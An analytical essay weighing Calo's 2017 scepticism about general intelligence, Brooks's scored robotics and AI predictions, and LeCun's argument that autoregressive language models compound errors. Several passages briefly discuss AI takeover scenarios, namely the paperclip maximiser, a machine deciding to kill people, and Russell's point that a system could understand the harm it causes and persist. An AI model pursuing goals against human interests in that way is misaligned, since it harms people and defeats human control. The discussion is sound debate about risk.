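# How far machine learning is from general intelligence, and whether warnings of an AI catastrophe come from outsiders

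## The 2017 claim and what it would take to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how long such a machine would take to build. A separate dispute is about whether AI more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. That dispute reached a wide audience after 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that machines far more intelligent than people are a real prospect and a serious threat.

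Ryan Calo, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), took a position on both matters in about four pages. Calo is a law professor at the University of Washington who had hosted the first White House workshop on AI policy. He wrote the essay as a primer for policymakers, and the UC Davis Law Review published it in December 2017. Most of it deals with biased algorithms, weapons, safety certification, privacy and jobs. Part III, "On the AI Apocalypse", explains why he gives human extinction so little room. It contains four statements that are easy to run together:

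- Nothing in the literature on machine learning, search, reinforcement learning or any other part of AI points towards a full model of even a "lower mammal's" intelligence, let alone a person's.
- Some say this explains why warnings of an AI apocalypse come almost exclusively from people who have not worked in the field, such as the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Bostrom.
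- The mainstream of the field thinks that people are hundreds of years from knowing how to build a machine that could form an intent to do harm.
- Attention to the remote danger has an opportunity cost, because it draws policymakers and research money away from harms that AI already causes.

Calo puts some of the four forward more strongly than others. He credits the statement about the literature to "prominent voices" in AI, but adds that they argued it convincingly, so it is fair to call it his view too. He only reports the explanation of who gives the warnings ("some say").

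### The terms

Machine learning means building programs that improve at a task by adjusting to data, rather than following rules written by people as older programs did. One of Calo's examples from 2017 is the diagnosis of precancerous moles. Developers give a program many thousands of photographs of skin that doctors have labelled. The program predicts a label for each, and after every error the training procedure slightly changes the program's numbers, until its predictions mostly match the doctors' labels. The programs that do this best are neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable connections.

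Search means finding a good answer by generating and comparing many possible steps. The chess programs of 2017 worked this way. A program such as Stockfish generated its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line and chose the move that led to the best score if the opponent replied well. It examined tens of millions of positions a second.

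Reinforcement learning means training a system by rewarding it for the outcomes of its actions. In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. It played millions of games against itself, with a win as the reward, and shifted towards the moves that had led to wins. AlphaGo Zero also used a neural network and looked ahead by search, so the three techniques on Calo's list can be combined in one program.

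The list does not include language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. In 2017 they were mostly components of translation and speech-recognition software, and few people would have thought to name them. They have since become central to the argument. They are still built with methods that were on the list, since learning to predict text is machine learning and much of the further training is reinforcement learning.

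"General intelligence" causes more trouble than any of these, because writers set very different standards for it. In a footnote, Calo uses AGI for systems that can do tasks in more than one domain "without necessarily mastering all cognitive tasks". A present-day chatbot that translates, writes software and solves equations easily meets that definition. In Part III, however, he means a machine that rivals people across all domains. Some surveys of researchers use a still stricter definition, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People may therefore agree completely about what machines can do, yet disagree about whether general intelligence has arrived or is decades off.

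### What the footnotes support

Calo cites one source for the statement about the literature, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, a short magazine article from March 2015. It quotes or paraphrases three researchers. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, thought the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called human-level AI a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of modern neural networks, complained of fear-mongering. The article does not review any research on machine learning, search or reinforcement learning, and it does not mention mammals. The longer online companion, *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), which Calo does not cite, includes a displayed quotation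 to the effect that machines with a mouse's intelligence would be a baffling achievement in the near future.

According to the same footnote, the Australian computer scientist Mary-Anne Williams once told him that people had worked on AI since the 1950s and robots were now about as smart as insects. Her remark describes where robots stood, but gives no reason to think that the methods then in use would stop at that level.

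So the support for a sweeping statement about a technical literature is a small amount of expert testimony. This doesn't make the statement false. The three people quoted had spent years on neural networks and were worth listening to, and the reporter wrote that he had picked his researchers for their experience, not their published opinions. But the source cited in the footnote contains no argument for why these methods must fall short. The wider claim that experts had "convincingly challenged" Bostrom rests on a New Yorker profile of him, and at least one person close to Calo had judged the book differently. Miles Brundage, whom Calo thanks in his acknowledgements, argued in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) that the risks Bostrom described could no longer be ignored.

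The statement about who gives the warnings also has a single footnote, to a July 2017 remark by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reported Brooks as saying, at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the people raising the alarm "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves".

Calo gives no footnote for "hundreds of years". He distinguishes three ways in which AI might destroy humanity: a machine might decide to kill people, it might kill them by accident while blindly pursuing some goal such as making paperclips, or malicious people might use it as a weapon. The figure applies only to a machine that forms an intent to harm. On the paperclip case, he finds it unlikely that a system could be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal and yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. As a report of mainstream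 opinion on general intelligence, "hundreds of years" would have been doubtful even in 2017, since researchers surveyed in those years typically gave dates some decades away. Kevin Kelly (2017), a sceptic about superhuman AI, wrote in Wired that April that nine leading figures on a conference panel had all called it inevitable and not far off. Nine panellists at a meeting on that subject are a poor sample of the field, though Calo offers no sample of researchers' views.

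Calo argues that worrying about an AI catastrophe takes attention from more pressing problems. He quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who says the trouble with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world. This is a judgement about priorities, and evidence about AI matters to it mainly by indicating how near the danger is, since the case for leaving a danger until later weakens as it gets closer. Calo concedes that if there is even a remote chance of catastrophe, then perhaps it deserves some attention.

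Calo makes two more concessions, which later retellings tend to omit. He names Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, as one of a "handful" of AI experts who publicly share Musk's worries. He also says he had attended several events where established computer scientists voiced some version of the doomsday scenario, and he points to the meetings of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) describes the institute's private gathering at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, which many of the field's leading figures attended. LeCun was among them, so attendance doesn't show that someone was worried. Still, Calo knew that some insiders were alarmed, and his phrase "almost exclusively" allows for them.

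### Three meanings of "no path"

Calo reports that his experts say there is "simply no path" to machine intelligence that rivals human intelligence. The phrase could mean at least three things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

The claim could mean that no existing system is general. This was true in 2017, when the best chess program could not play Go or find its way around a kitchen. To refute it, someone would have to produce a single system that handles roughly the full range of human intellectual work, including tasks its makers did not prepare it for. Success in one field, however hard, would not be enough. But we can learn very little from the claim about how long general intelligence will take, because the same kind of claim is true of every invention until it works. Williams's comparison with insects supports "no path" only in this sense.

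A much stronger meaning is that no known method would reach general intelligence even if people scaled it up and extended it. This meaning matters most for forecasts, because if it is right, general intelligence has to wait for a discovery that nobody can schedule. Otherwise, money and engineering may be enough. Evidence against it would accumulate if systems built on the methods of 2017 grew more general as developers added computing power and data, coped with problems unlike those in their training, and completed long pieces of work without help. Evidence for it would be a plateau, where developers spend far more and the same kinds of failure remain, or a sound argument that some method cannot in principle supply a needed ability.

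Calo's own history of the field fits poorly with this stronger meaning. Earlier in the essay he writes that nearly every technique in use, including neural networks, is decades old, and that the recent breakthroughs came from faster computers and more data. On that account, methods that had looked limited for a generation turned out to be capable of much more once people scaled them up. This does not show that they would achieve general intelligence, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring a method's limits from its current results.

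The word "extended" is also ambiguous. Any system that succeeds will contain some ideas that nobody had in 2017, so a sceptic can always say that those ideas were the missing discovery. Anyone designing a fair test has to decide in advance what counts as the same method. It seems reasonable to set the boundary at neural networks that learn from data by small corrections, with reinforcement learning and search added, since all of these were in the literature when Calo wrote. The transformer, the neural network design used in nearly all large language models, was also in the literature by then. Researchers at Google had published it in June 2017 as a way to improve machine translation.

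The remaining meaning of "no path" is that nobody can describe the route. The transformer illustrates this, since the right method can be in the literature without anyone being able to tell. Calo's wording, "points the way", is closest to this meaning. The claim looks right for 2017 in this sense. A document from the time would count against it if it laid out the steps in enough detail for others to follow and later work bore them out. Success in the 2020s would not by itself show that anyone could describe the route in 2017.

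In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known people to warn of an AI disaster, argued that the lack of a known route to general intelligence should reassure people very little. MetaFilter's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) quotes a sentence from his essay saying that key technologies have very often seemed decades away five years before they appeared, sometimes even to the scientists closest to them. One of his examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off. They flew in 1903. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprinted Yudkowsky's conclusion that people who wait will probably wait until it is too late to help much. A MetaFilter reader objected that AI has had the opposite problem, having been ten years away for longer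 than the reader had been alive. Both are right about the history, and their examples suggest that the lack of a known route is weak evidence that general intelligence is either near or far.

The phrase "even a lower mammal" also complicates any test, because it implies a single scale of intelligence, with insects at the bottom, mice higher up and people at the top, which machines must move up in order. Chess programs already didn't fit that scale by 2017, because they could do something no mouse can. A machine might come to do most of the intellectual work that people are paid for and still be worse than a mouse at crossing a cluttered room. Taken literally, Calo's sentence would then still be true, but it would be no guide to how close machines were to the human abilities that matter for jobs or safety.

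### Who counts as an outsider

Calo's sentence about Musk, Hawking and Bostrom changed between draft and publication. He posted a draft dated 8 August 2017 online the next day, and the press picked it up quickly. Slashdot's *Why AI Won't Take Over The Earth* quoted it as saying that the three "possess no formal training in the field", while the published essay says they "lack work experience in the field". The hedge "some say" may have changed too. The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win* (2017) printed "This explains why" without the hedge, but an ellipsis comes just before "This", so the newspaper may have cut it.

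Training in AI and work experience in AI are different tests. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists artificial intelligence among the subjects of his first degree, at Gothenburg, and computational neuroscience as the topic of his master's thesis in London, so the draft's claim about training was wrong about him. The published version's claim about experience is more accurate, because his career has been in philosophy. A self-taught programmer who has built AI systems for a decade would have the experience without the training. Calo states that he has no formal training in AI himself, but this doesn't undermine his argument, since he relies on the opinions of people who have it.

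Work experience is a better test here than a degree. The claim rests on the idea that people who have struggled to make AI systems work know something that the alarmed do not, and a degree from the early 1990s would hardly supply it. An outsider, then, is someone who has not done technical research or engineering in AI. It helps to settle this definition before looking at names, because the standard can shift afterward. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* complained in 2015 that it kept changing: once some academics and business people had turned out to be worried, critics replied that no real experts were.

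"Almost exclusively" in Calo's sentence describes the share of people giving warnings who are outsiders, which is different from the share of insiders who are worried. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* addressed the second share when it granted that some AI researchers were extremely concerned but called them an extreme minority. Both shares can be small at once. If a field had 10,000 researchers and 3 per cent of them gave public warnings, those 300 people would be a small minority of the field but would far outnumber any list of worried celebrities.

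### Whether one claim supports the other

The methods of 2017 may or may not lead to general intelligence, regardless of who is warning of an AI catastrophe.

Even if the methods lead nowhere, insiders might still warn of a catastrophe, because they expect better methods or think the precautions will take decades to work out. Bengio held part of this view at the time. In the interview *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), he said that people who feared dangerously intelligent machines misunderstood the state of computer science. The LessWrong discussion *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* quotes an exchange in which he was asked whether it was still important to think now about the eventual consequences, and he answered "Absolutely". A commenter there said LeCun also thought that advanced AI was far from imminent and that it was good some people were thinking about its long-term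 safety.

Even if the methods do lead to general intelligence, the loudest warnings might still come from outsiders. Engineers spend their days dealing with failures and may regard talk about the far future as unprofessional. Some have salaries and shares that depend on the field's reputation. Newspapers are also more likely to quote Hawking than a little-known researcher.

The word "explains" is the hardest part of Calo's second statement to support. For the explanation to hold, there must be no path, the warnings must come from outsiders, and the outsiders must be worried *because* they don't know that there is no path. Establishing the last part would take evidence that people grow less worried as they learn more about how the systems work, which a list of names can't provide. One would also have to rule out that calmer people are the ones who choose the field in the first place.

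The lack of alarm among people building AI systems in 2017 could still be some evidence that general intelligence was far away, whatever the reason for outsiders' fears. This more modest inference depends on builders being good judges of how fast their systems will improve, a skill that building them does not obviously provide. Someone can know why a robot drops a cup today without knowing how many years it will go on dropping cups. Testing whether insiders can predict progress would mean collecting forecasts with dates from people inside and outside the field and checking them against what happened.

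## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions about robots and AI

Rodney Brooks, whose remark about outsiders Calo cited, is one of the few people in AI who have published a long list of dated forecasts and then scored them every year. He began graduate work in AI in January 1976, later ran a large laboratory at MIT, and started building humanoid robots there in 1992. iRobot, which he co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and another of his companies delivered thousands of two-armed robots to factories.

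Brooks discounted Musk and Hawking in July 2017 because, he told an audience at MIT, people in the field "know how hard it is to get anything to work at product level". Axios reported that Gil Pratt of the Toyota Institute and Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics expressed similar views at the same event. All three were drawing on their experience in robotics, the part of AI where progress has since been slowest. The difficulty of making a product is also better evidence of when machines will be widely used than of when someone will first get one to work.

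### Seven errors in predicting AI

That September, Brooks (2017) set out his reasoning in an essay on seven errors behind mistaken predictions about AI. He sorted the predictions into four kinds: AGI, a "Singularity" in which machines take over AI research and improve themselves without limit, capable machines whose values don't match ours, and machines that actively dislike people. He noted which kinds of prediction each error undermines most, and four of the seven errors bear on AGI.

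The best known is the confusion of performance with competence. If a stranger in a foreign city gives you clear directions in your own language, it makes sense to ask them how to pay on the bus too. Brooks argued that people wrongly make the same inference about machines. An image-labelling program of 2017 could correctly label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. Any adult who could do that could also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play, but the program could only label more photographs.

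A related error comes from what Marvin Minsky called "suitcase words", which carry many meanings. People who hear that a machine "learns" imagine it learning as a person does, but in 2017 engineers had to prepare the data and design a custom structure for each new problem.

The third error Brooks sees in predictions about AGI is assuming that progress is exponential. He used to show research sponsors that the storage in a $400 iPod had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 held 256, because customers had stopped needing more. He called the success of deep learning (machine learning with neural networks of many layers) an isolated event that took thirty years to achieve, and he saw no law that determined when the next one would come. The fourth error is expecting too much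 of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Brooks thought people were probably making both mistakes about AI, but that its long-run effects were still a very long way off.

Brooks counted slow deployment against three of his four kinds of prediction, but not against predictions about AGI. This seems right, because keeping old systems in use can delay the effects of an invention by decades without delaying the invention itself. He had seen factory computers still running Windows 3.0, which came out in 1990.

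His record on deployment itself is good. In 2017 he guessed that self-driving cars might need four to six decades from their first motorway drive, in 1987, to reach real deployment. Brooks (2026) reports in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which puts the outcome near the early end of his range. He also argues that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, and that reshaping an economy takes over 50. When a reader asked whether AI was shortening these cycles, he replied that people had believed the same in all his historical examples. But people took up chatbots much faster than his time scales suggest, though using a chatbot is a smaller step than rebuilding a business around one. His examples are also all technologies that people had to install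 and adapt to by themselves, whereas a machine that could do most office work could do some of the adapting too.

The Frisbee example is out of date, because current language models that accept images can answer all of Brooks's questions about the photograph. He also wrote in 2017 that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first course. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) credits coding assistants with real progress in what he calls a narrow field. The principle behind the Frisbee example is still sound. When Brooks first used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for calling functions in Apple's software that did not exist. So anyone who wants to know what a model can do has to test each ability directly.

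The principle applies to failures as well as successes, though Brooks mentions this less often. A person who couldn't find their way around an unfamiliar house would probably be bad at mathematics too, but inferring the same about a machine is as unsafe as the inference about the Frisbee.

In the essay, Brooks also argued against the fear that a machine might destroy humanity while making paperclips. He wrote that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that the machine might understand them and carry on, because nothing in its goals would make them count as problems. Russell's argument is stronger, since a machine can understand that it is causing harm without having any goal to avoid it. But his reply does not address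 Brooks's other argument, which is that he expects people to live with weaker, merely annoying machines long before any dangerous ones, and to adjust as they go. That is reassuring only if progress is slow enough to leave time for adjusting.

Brooks thought that AGI was possible in principle but much further away than most pundits said, and that people might not be clever enough to build it.

### The predictions of 1 January 2018

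Four months later, in *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) put dates to his views on self-driving cars, space travel, and robotics and AI. His starting point was that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He promised to score the predictions every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He labeled them "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime," which means not before 2050.

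The table lists the main predictions about AI and robots. The marks come from the January 2026 scorecard and a July 2026 follow-up, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's own marking by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The popular press starts to report that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Met |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Met in 2023, by language models |
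| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repeated patterns | Laboratory no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that brings a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No demonstration; 2028 date called correct early |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Called correct early |
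| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory no earlier than 2026, products no earlier than 2030 (expensive) and 2035 (affordable) | No demonstration; products open |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
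| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's as a six-year-old has | Not in my lifetime | Open |

In January 2026, Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well and that, if anything, he had been a little too optimistic.

### How far the scoring holds up

Brooks (2021) counted his prediction about the press as met, largely because of an article in The Economist. The headline he quotes, that an understanding of AI's limitations was starting to sink in, is much milder than a claim that the era of deep learning was over. The prediction was also about what newspapers would print, so it could come true even if they were wrong. Deep learning had its greatest public success two years later.

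Brooks (2024) counted that success as the next big thing *beyond* deep learning and claimed victory for his prediction, admitting to some luck. He had the year right, and he had also said in 2018 that the key papers would already exist, as the transformer paper did. But language models are deep learning. He writes in the January 2026 scorecard that they are built on the same kind of networks, with many more layers. In his January 2022 entry, reprinted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), he noted two or three candidates, all from the deep learning tradition, and concluded that there was still no completely new next big thing. A year later he leaned towards "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with older methods based on explicit symbols. If he had kept to his 2022 standard, the prediction would still be open.

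If "beyond" means only "after", the prediction is a good one about timing. The word matters for Calo's claim because an advance that needed a new kind of method would have supported the view that the methods of 2017 could not lead much further. The next advance came from scaling up the transformer, which was one of those methods.

In the same January 2021 scorecard, Brooks also dismissed GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, as a mirage whose output "will not let it be part of any serious product". He pointed to inputs that showed it lacked ordinary understanding. Those failures were real, but in less than two years OpenAI had turned a descendant of GPT-3 into ChatGPT. In January 2024 Brooks warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be imminent. Hiltzik (2024) repeated the warning in the Los Angeles Times, in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, but no such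 winter has come.

A different problem with the "no earlier than" entries is that, under the rules in the 2023 scorecard, they count as entirely accurate if the predicted event has not happened when the year arrives. Someone who predicted that nothing difficult would ever happen would get all of them right. By January 2023 Brooks had marked 14 dates across his three tables as correct and one as too pessimistic, and the form of the predictions accounts for part of that score. A "by" entry is riskier, but every "by" entry he has scored in the AI table concerns what people write or agree on. The one entry that gave a plain year for a machine's ability, the conversational agent in use in 2025, is a miss by his own marking.

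Brooks doesn't always treat the label as only a lower limit. In July 2026 he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger", because nobody had yet shown one in a laboratory. A lack of progress cannot endanger a prediction that something will not happen before 2030. His remark makes sense only if he also meant the dates as rough guesses about when the robots would arrive. If his dates are read that way, he has often been too optimistic about robots.

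These entries still have some value, because Brooks wrote them to counter people who were promising much earlier dates. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020, and there were none. Brooks was bold and correct to answer forecasts like that with "not yet", but that answer is much less useful for judging whether something is ten years away or a hundred.

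Brooks has been lenient at least once when one of his predictions seemed to be failing. He predicted that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would run in a major US city before 2032. Waymo appears to offer one. Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like this, where something seems to have arrived early but people are still helping behind the scenes, here by advising the cars remotely. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymos blocking junctions while they waited for human advice. But in July 2026 he agreed to count such services when he judged another prediction, about how many cities would have them by 2028. By that standard, the 2032 prediction looks wrong.

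The animal and child entries are the closest to general intelligence and the hardest to score. Brooks wrote beside the mouse entry that he would need a new blog post to explain it. The dog entry depends on how a robot "seems", and the child entry on whether it has "any real idea" of its own existence. People already disagree about whether a chatbot that talks fluently about itself has such an idea.

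### Moravec's paradox and the lower mammal

Brooks has therefore been a better guide to robots than to language models. Moravec's paradox explains much of this difference. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about.

The usual explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people don't notice the difficulty. Algebra is recent, and it feels hard because human brains aren't specialized for it. So how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Physical skills are also hard for machine learning because there are hardly any records of what people's fingertips feel, whereas people have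 written down an enormous amount of reasoning. Brooks thinks the makers of humanoid robots are therefore collecting the wrong data, and that their training methods ignore forces and inertia.

In the 2021 scorecard, Brooks gives the example of his 18-month-old grandson, who faced doors with four different locks he had never seen before. Apart from tugging at the door to check whether it would open, the boy ignored the wood and went straight for the lock, trying various grips and movements. Brooks estimates that knowing where to direct attention cuts the number of things to try by a factor of about a hundred, compared with a program that learns everything from scratch.

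Moravec's paradox helps explain why Calo's "lower mammal" is a poor benchmark. If seeing and moving are harder to automate than mathematics, a machine's failure to do what a mouse can is weak evidence that human intellectual work will take even longer to automate.

Language models have become good at programming and mathematics while robots still struggle with stairs. This is hard to explain if abstract thought has to grow out of bodily skill, as one could argue to show that progress without such skill must soon stop. Brooks, who has worked for some forty years on robots that act directly in the world, is sympathetic to the idea that intelligence needs a body.

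### What robots could do by 2026

In July 2026 Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could cope with the steps and clutter of an ordinary home. He wrote that the homes in company videos were film sets with wide walkways and no people. Four-year-olds, by contrast, can walk into a house for the first time, climb the stairs and open doors with unfamiliar handles. Brooks also had not seen a robot that could reliably do even one of the main tasks of elder care, such as helping someone out of bed.

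Brooks criticizes humanoid robots more harshly in the January scorecard. He says the ones that dance and somersault have practised on the same floor where they perform, and that when companies show robots handling objects in front of a live audience, a person is operating them remotely. The humanoids' batteries last for minutes, and the robots are unsafe to stand near when they walk. The clearest improvement he found in robot hands was in suction grippers, which have become much better at picking items from a jumbled pile.

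Brooks has a financial interest here, because his present company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots. But the heads of humanoid robot companies, who have the opposite interest, have also tried to calm expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal story of 25 December 2025 quoted in the January scorecard. Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. Brooks's tests don't capture all the progress in robotics. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although a robot on wheels cannot climb steps.

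In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) calls this a golden age for putting robots to work, because computing power is plentiful and cheap parts are available from phones and electric scooters. His doubts are about reliability. In January 2025 he proposed a rule that a robot technology needs at least ten years after its first laboratory demonstration to work 99.9 per cent of the time, and ten more for each further nine. He says real work needs between four and six nines, which would take 20 to 40 years under his rule. He gives no data for the rule, and better learning methods might shorten the wait. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks (2025) makes the bolder forecast that the dexterity of robots in use will still be "pathetic" compared with that of human hands after 2036. Unlike the mouse entry, this forecast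 could clearly fail within ten years.

### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Clumsy robots are no obstacle to general intelligence if it means the ability to do the full range of *intellectual* tasks, or if it is defined as loosely as in Calo's footnote. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, the answer depends on how much of that work is physical. The largest surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence, which requires physical skill because its "every task" includes nursing and plumbing. However, those surveys ask when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, so Brooks's argument about slow adoption doesn't apply to them.

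Brooks's own definition of AGI puts the most weight on having a body. In the 2017 essay he described the aim of AGI research as autonomous agents that operate "much like beings in the world". By that standard he can reasonably say that AGI is far off, and someone could agree with him while expecting machines to do most office work within a few years.

In the mouse entry, Brooks also asked for something that doesn't depend on having a body: an ongoing existence, in which no day repeats another. A mouse that finds food behind a cupboard will go back the next day. A language model normally doesn't change after training, however many people use it, and works from the text it is given. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that a coherent conversational agent would need some form of memory for past events, and probably continuous updating of the model, and that research on both had some way to go. Developers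 partly get around the problem by having a system keep notes and read them later, but this is more like consulting a diary than acquiring a skill. People get better at most intellectual jobs by doing them, so a machine that can't learn this way falls short of the full range of intellectual tasks.

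## The argument that predicting text cannot produce general intelligence

Brooks's complaint that a language model stops changing after training is part of a wider technical case against such models as a route to general intelligence. Its best-known proponents are Yann LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks behind modern image recognition, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They give reasons why a particular method must fall short, which the magazine article that Calo cited did not do, although LeCun appeared in it. Their claim is also narrower than Calo's, because they reject language models as a path to general intelligence without claiming that machine learning has no path to it.

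### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose someone types "The capital of France is". The program passes these tokens through a neural network, which outputs a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 or more. "Paris" might get 95 per cent and "the" 1 per cent. The program picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. It then runs the network on the longer text, repeating these steps until it picks a marker that ends the answer.

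Engineers call this process autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. No separate memory carries over between steps. As *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out, any concept or strategy has to arise again at each step from the text so far.

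Models learn to do this mainly by predicting the next token of existing text. Since 2024 developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The resulting "reasoning models" still produce text one token at a time, but they write out their working at length before they answer, often with false starts and corrections.

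### Compounding errors

LeCun's best-known argument is that errors accumulate as a language model generates text. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes his slides from September 2025. Each new token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent and an answer that leaves this set never returns, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. LeCun wrote that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

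| Chance of an unrepaired error at each step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% |

LeCun anticipated the objection that developers can make *e* smaller. In posts reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that better training reduces *e* but the answer still diverges exponentially.

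This is true, but it matters less than it sounds, because a small gain in accuracy lets a model complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to one half. The answer is about 0.69 divided by *e*, the error rate per step, so a model that errs once in 100 steps gets through 69 steps, and one that errs once in 1,000 gets through 693. That improvement, from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy, is tiny on a test of single steps, but it can extend the feasible task from an hour's work to a day's. The paper uses this to explain how time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems complete half the time, can keep doubling while scores on short tests barely move.

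The bottom row of the table also describes a system that errs once in 1,000 steps but catches and repairs 99 per cent of its errors. Only one step in 100,000 then causes a permanent error, and 10,000 steps succeed about 90 per cent of the time instead of almost never. So the argument depends heavily on whether errors are permanent. Miranda (2026) likewise argues in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, but that we need to test whether real systems meet its assumptions.

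A language model's errors are not independent of one another, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, although LeCun's argument assumes they are. LeCun himself called this a strong assumption. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the risk of error is concentrated in a few key tokens, where there is a real choice about what comes next, while most tokens are nearly automatic. If only 500 tokens in a 10,000-token answer were risky, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the answer would be right about 61 per cent of the time.

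But dependence between errors can also reduce accuracy. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that after an error, the model predicts every later token from a corrupted text, which pulls its predictions away from the right ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of many common words, each assigned a whole number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but without written reasoning, even the best had less than an even chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake.

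Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant *e* can't explain. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns, inserting wrong totals at rates they chose. The more errors they inserted, the more new errors the model made at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. This is a stronger version of LeCun's worry than his formula, because earlier errors make later ones more likely.

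Earlier mistakes in the record did not change the accuracy of reasoning models, which could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. All of these models are autoregressive, so this huge improvement came from more training of a familiar kind, without the major redesign that LeCun said was necessary.

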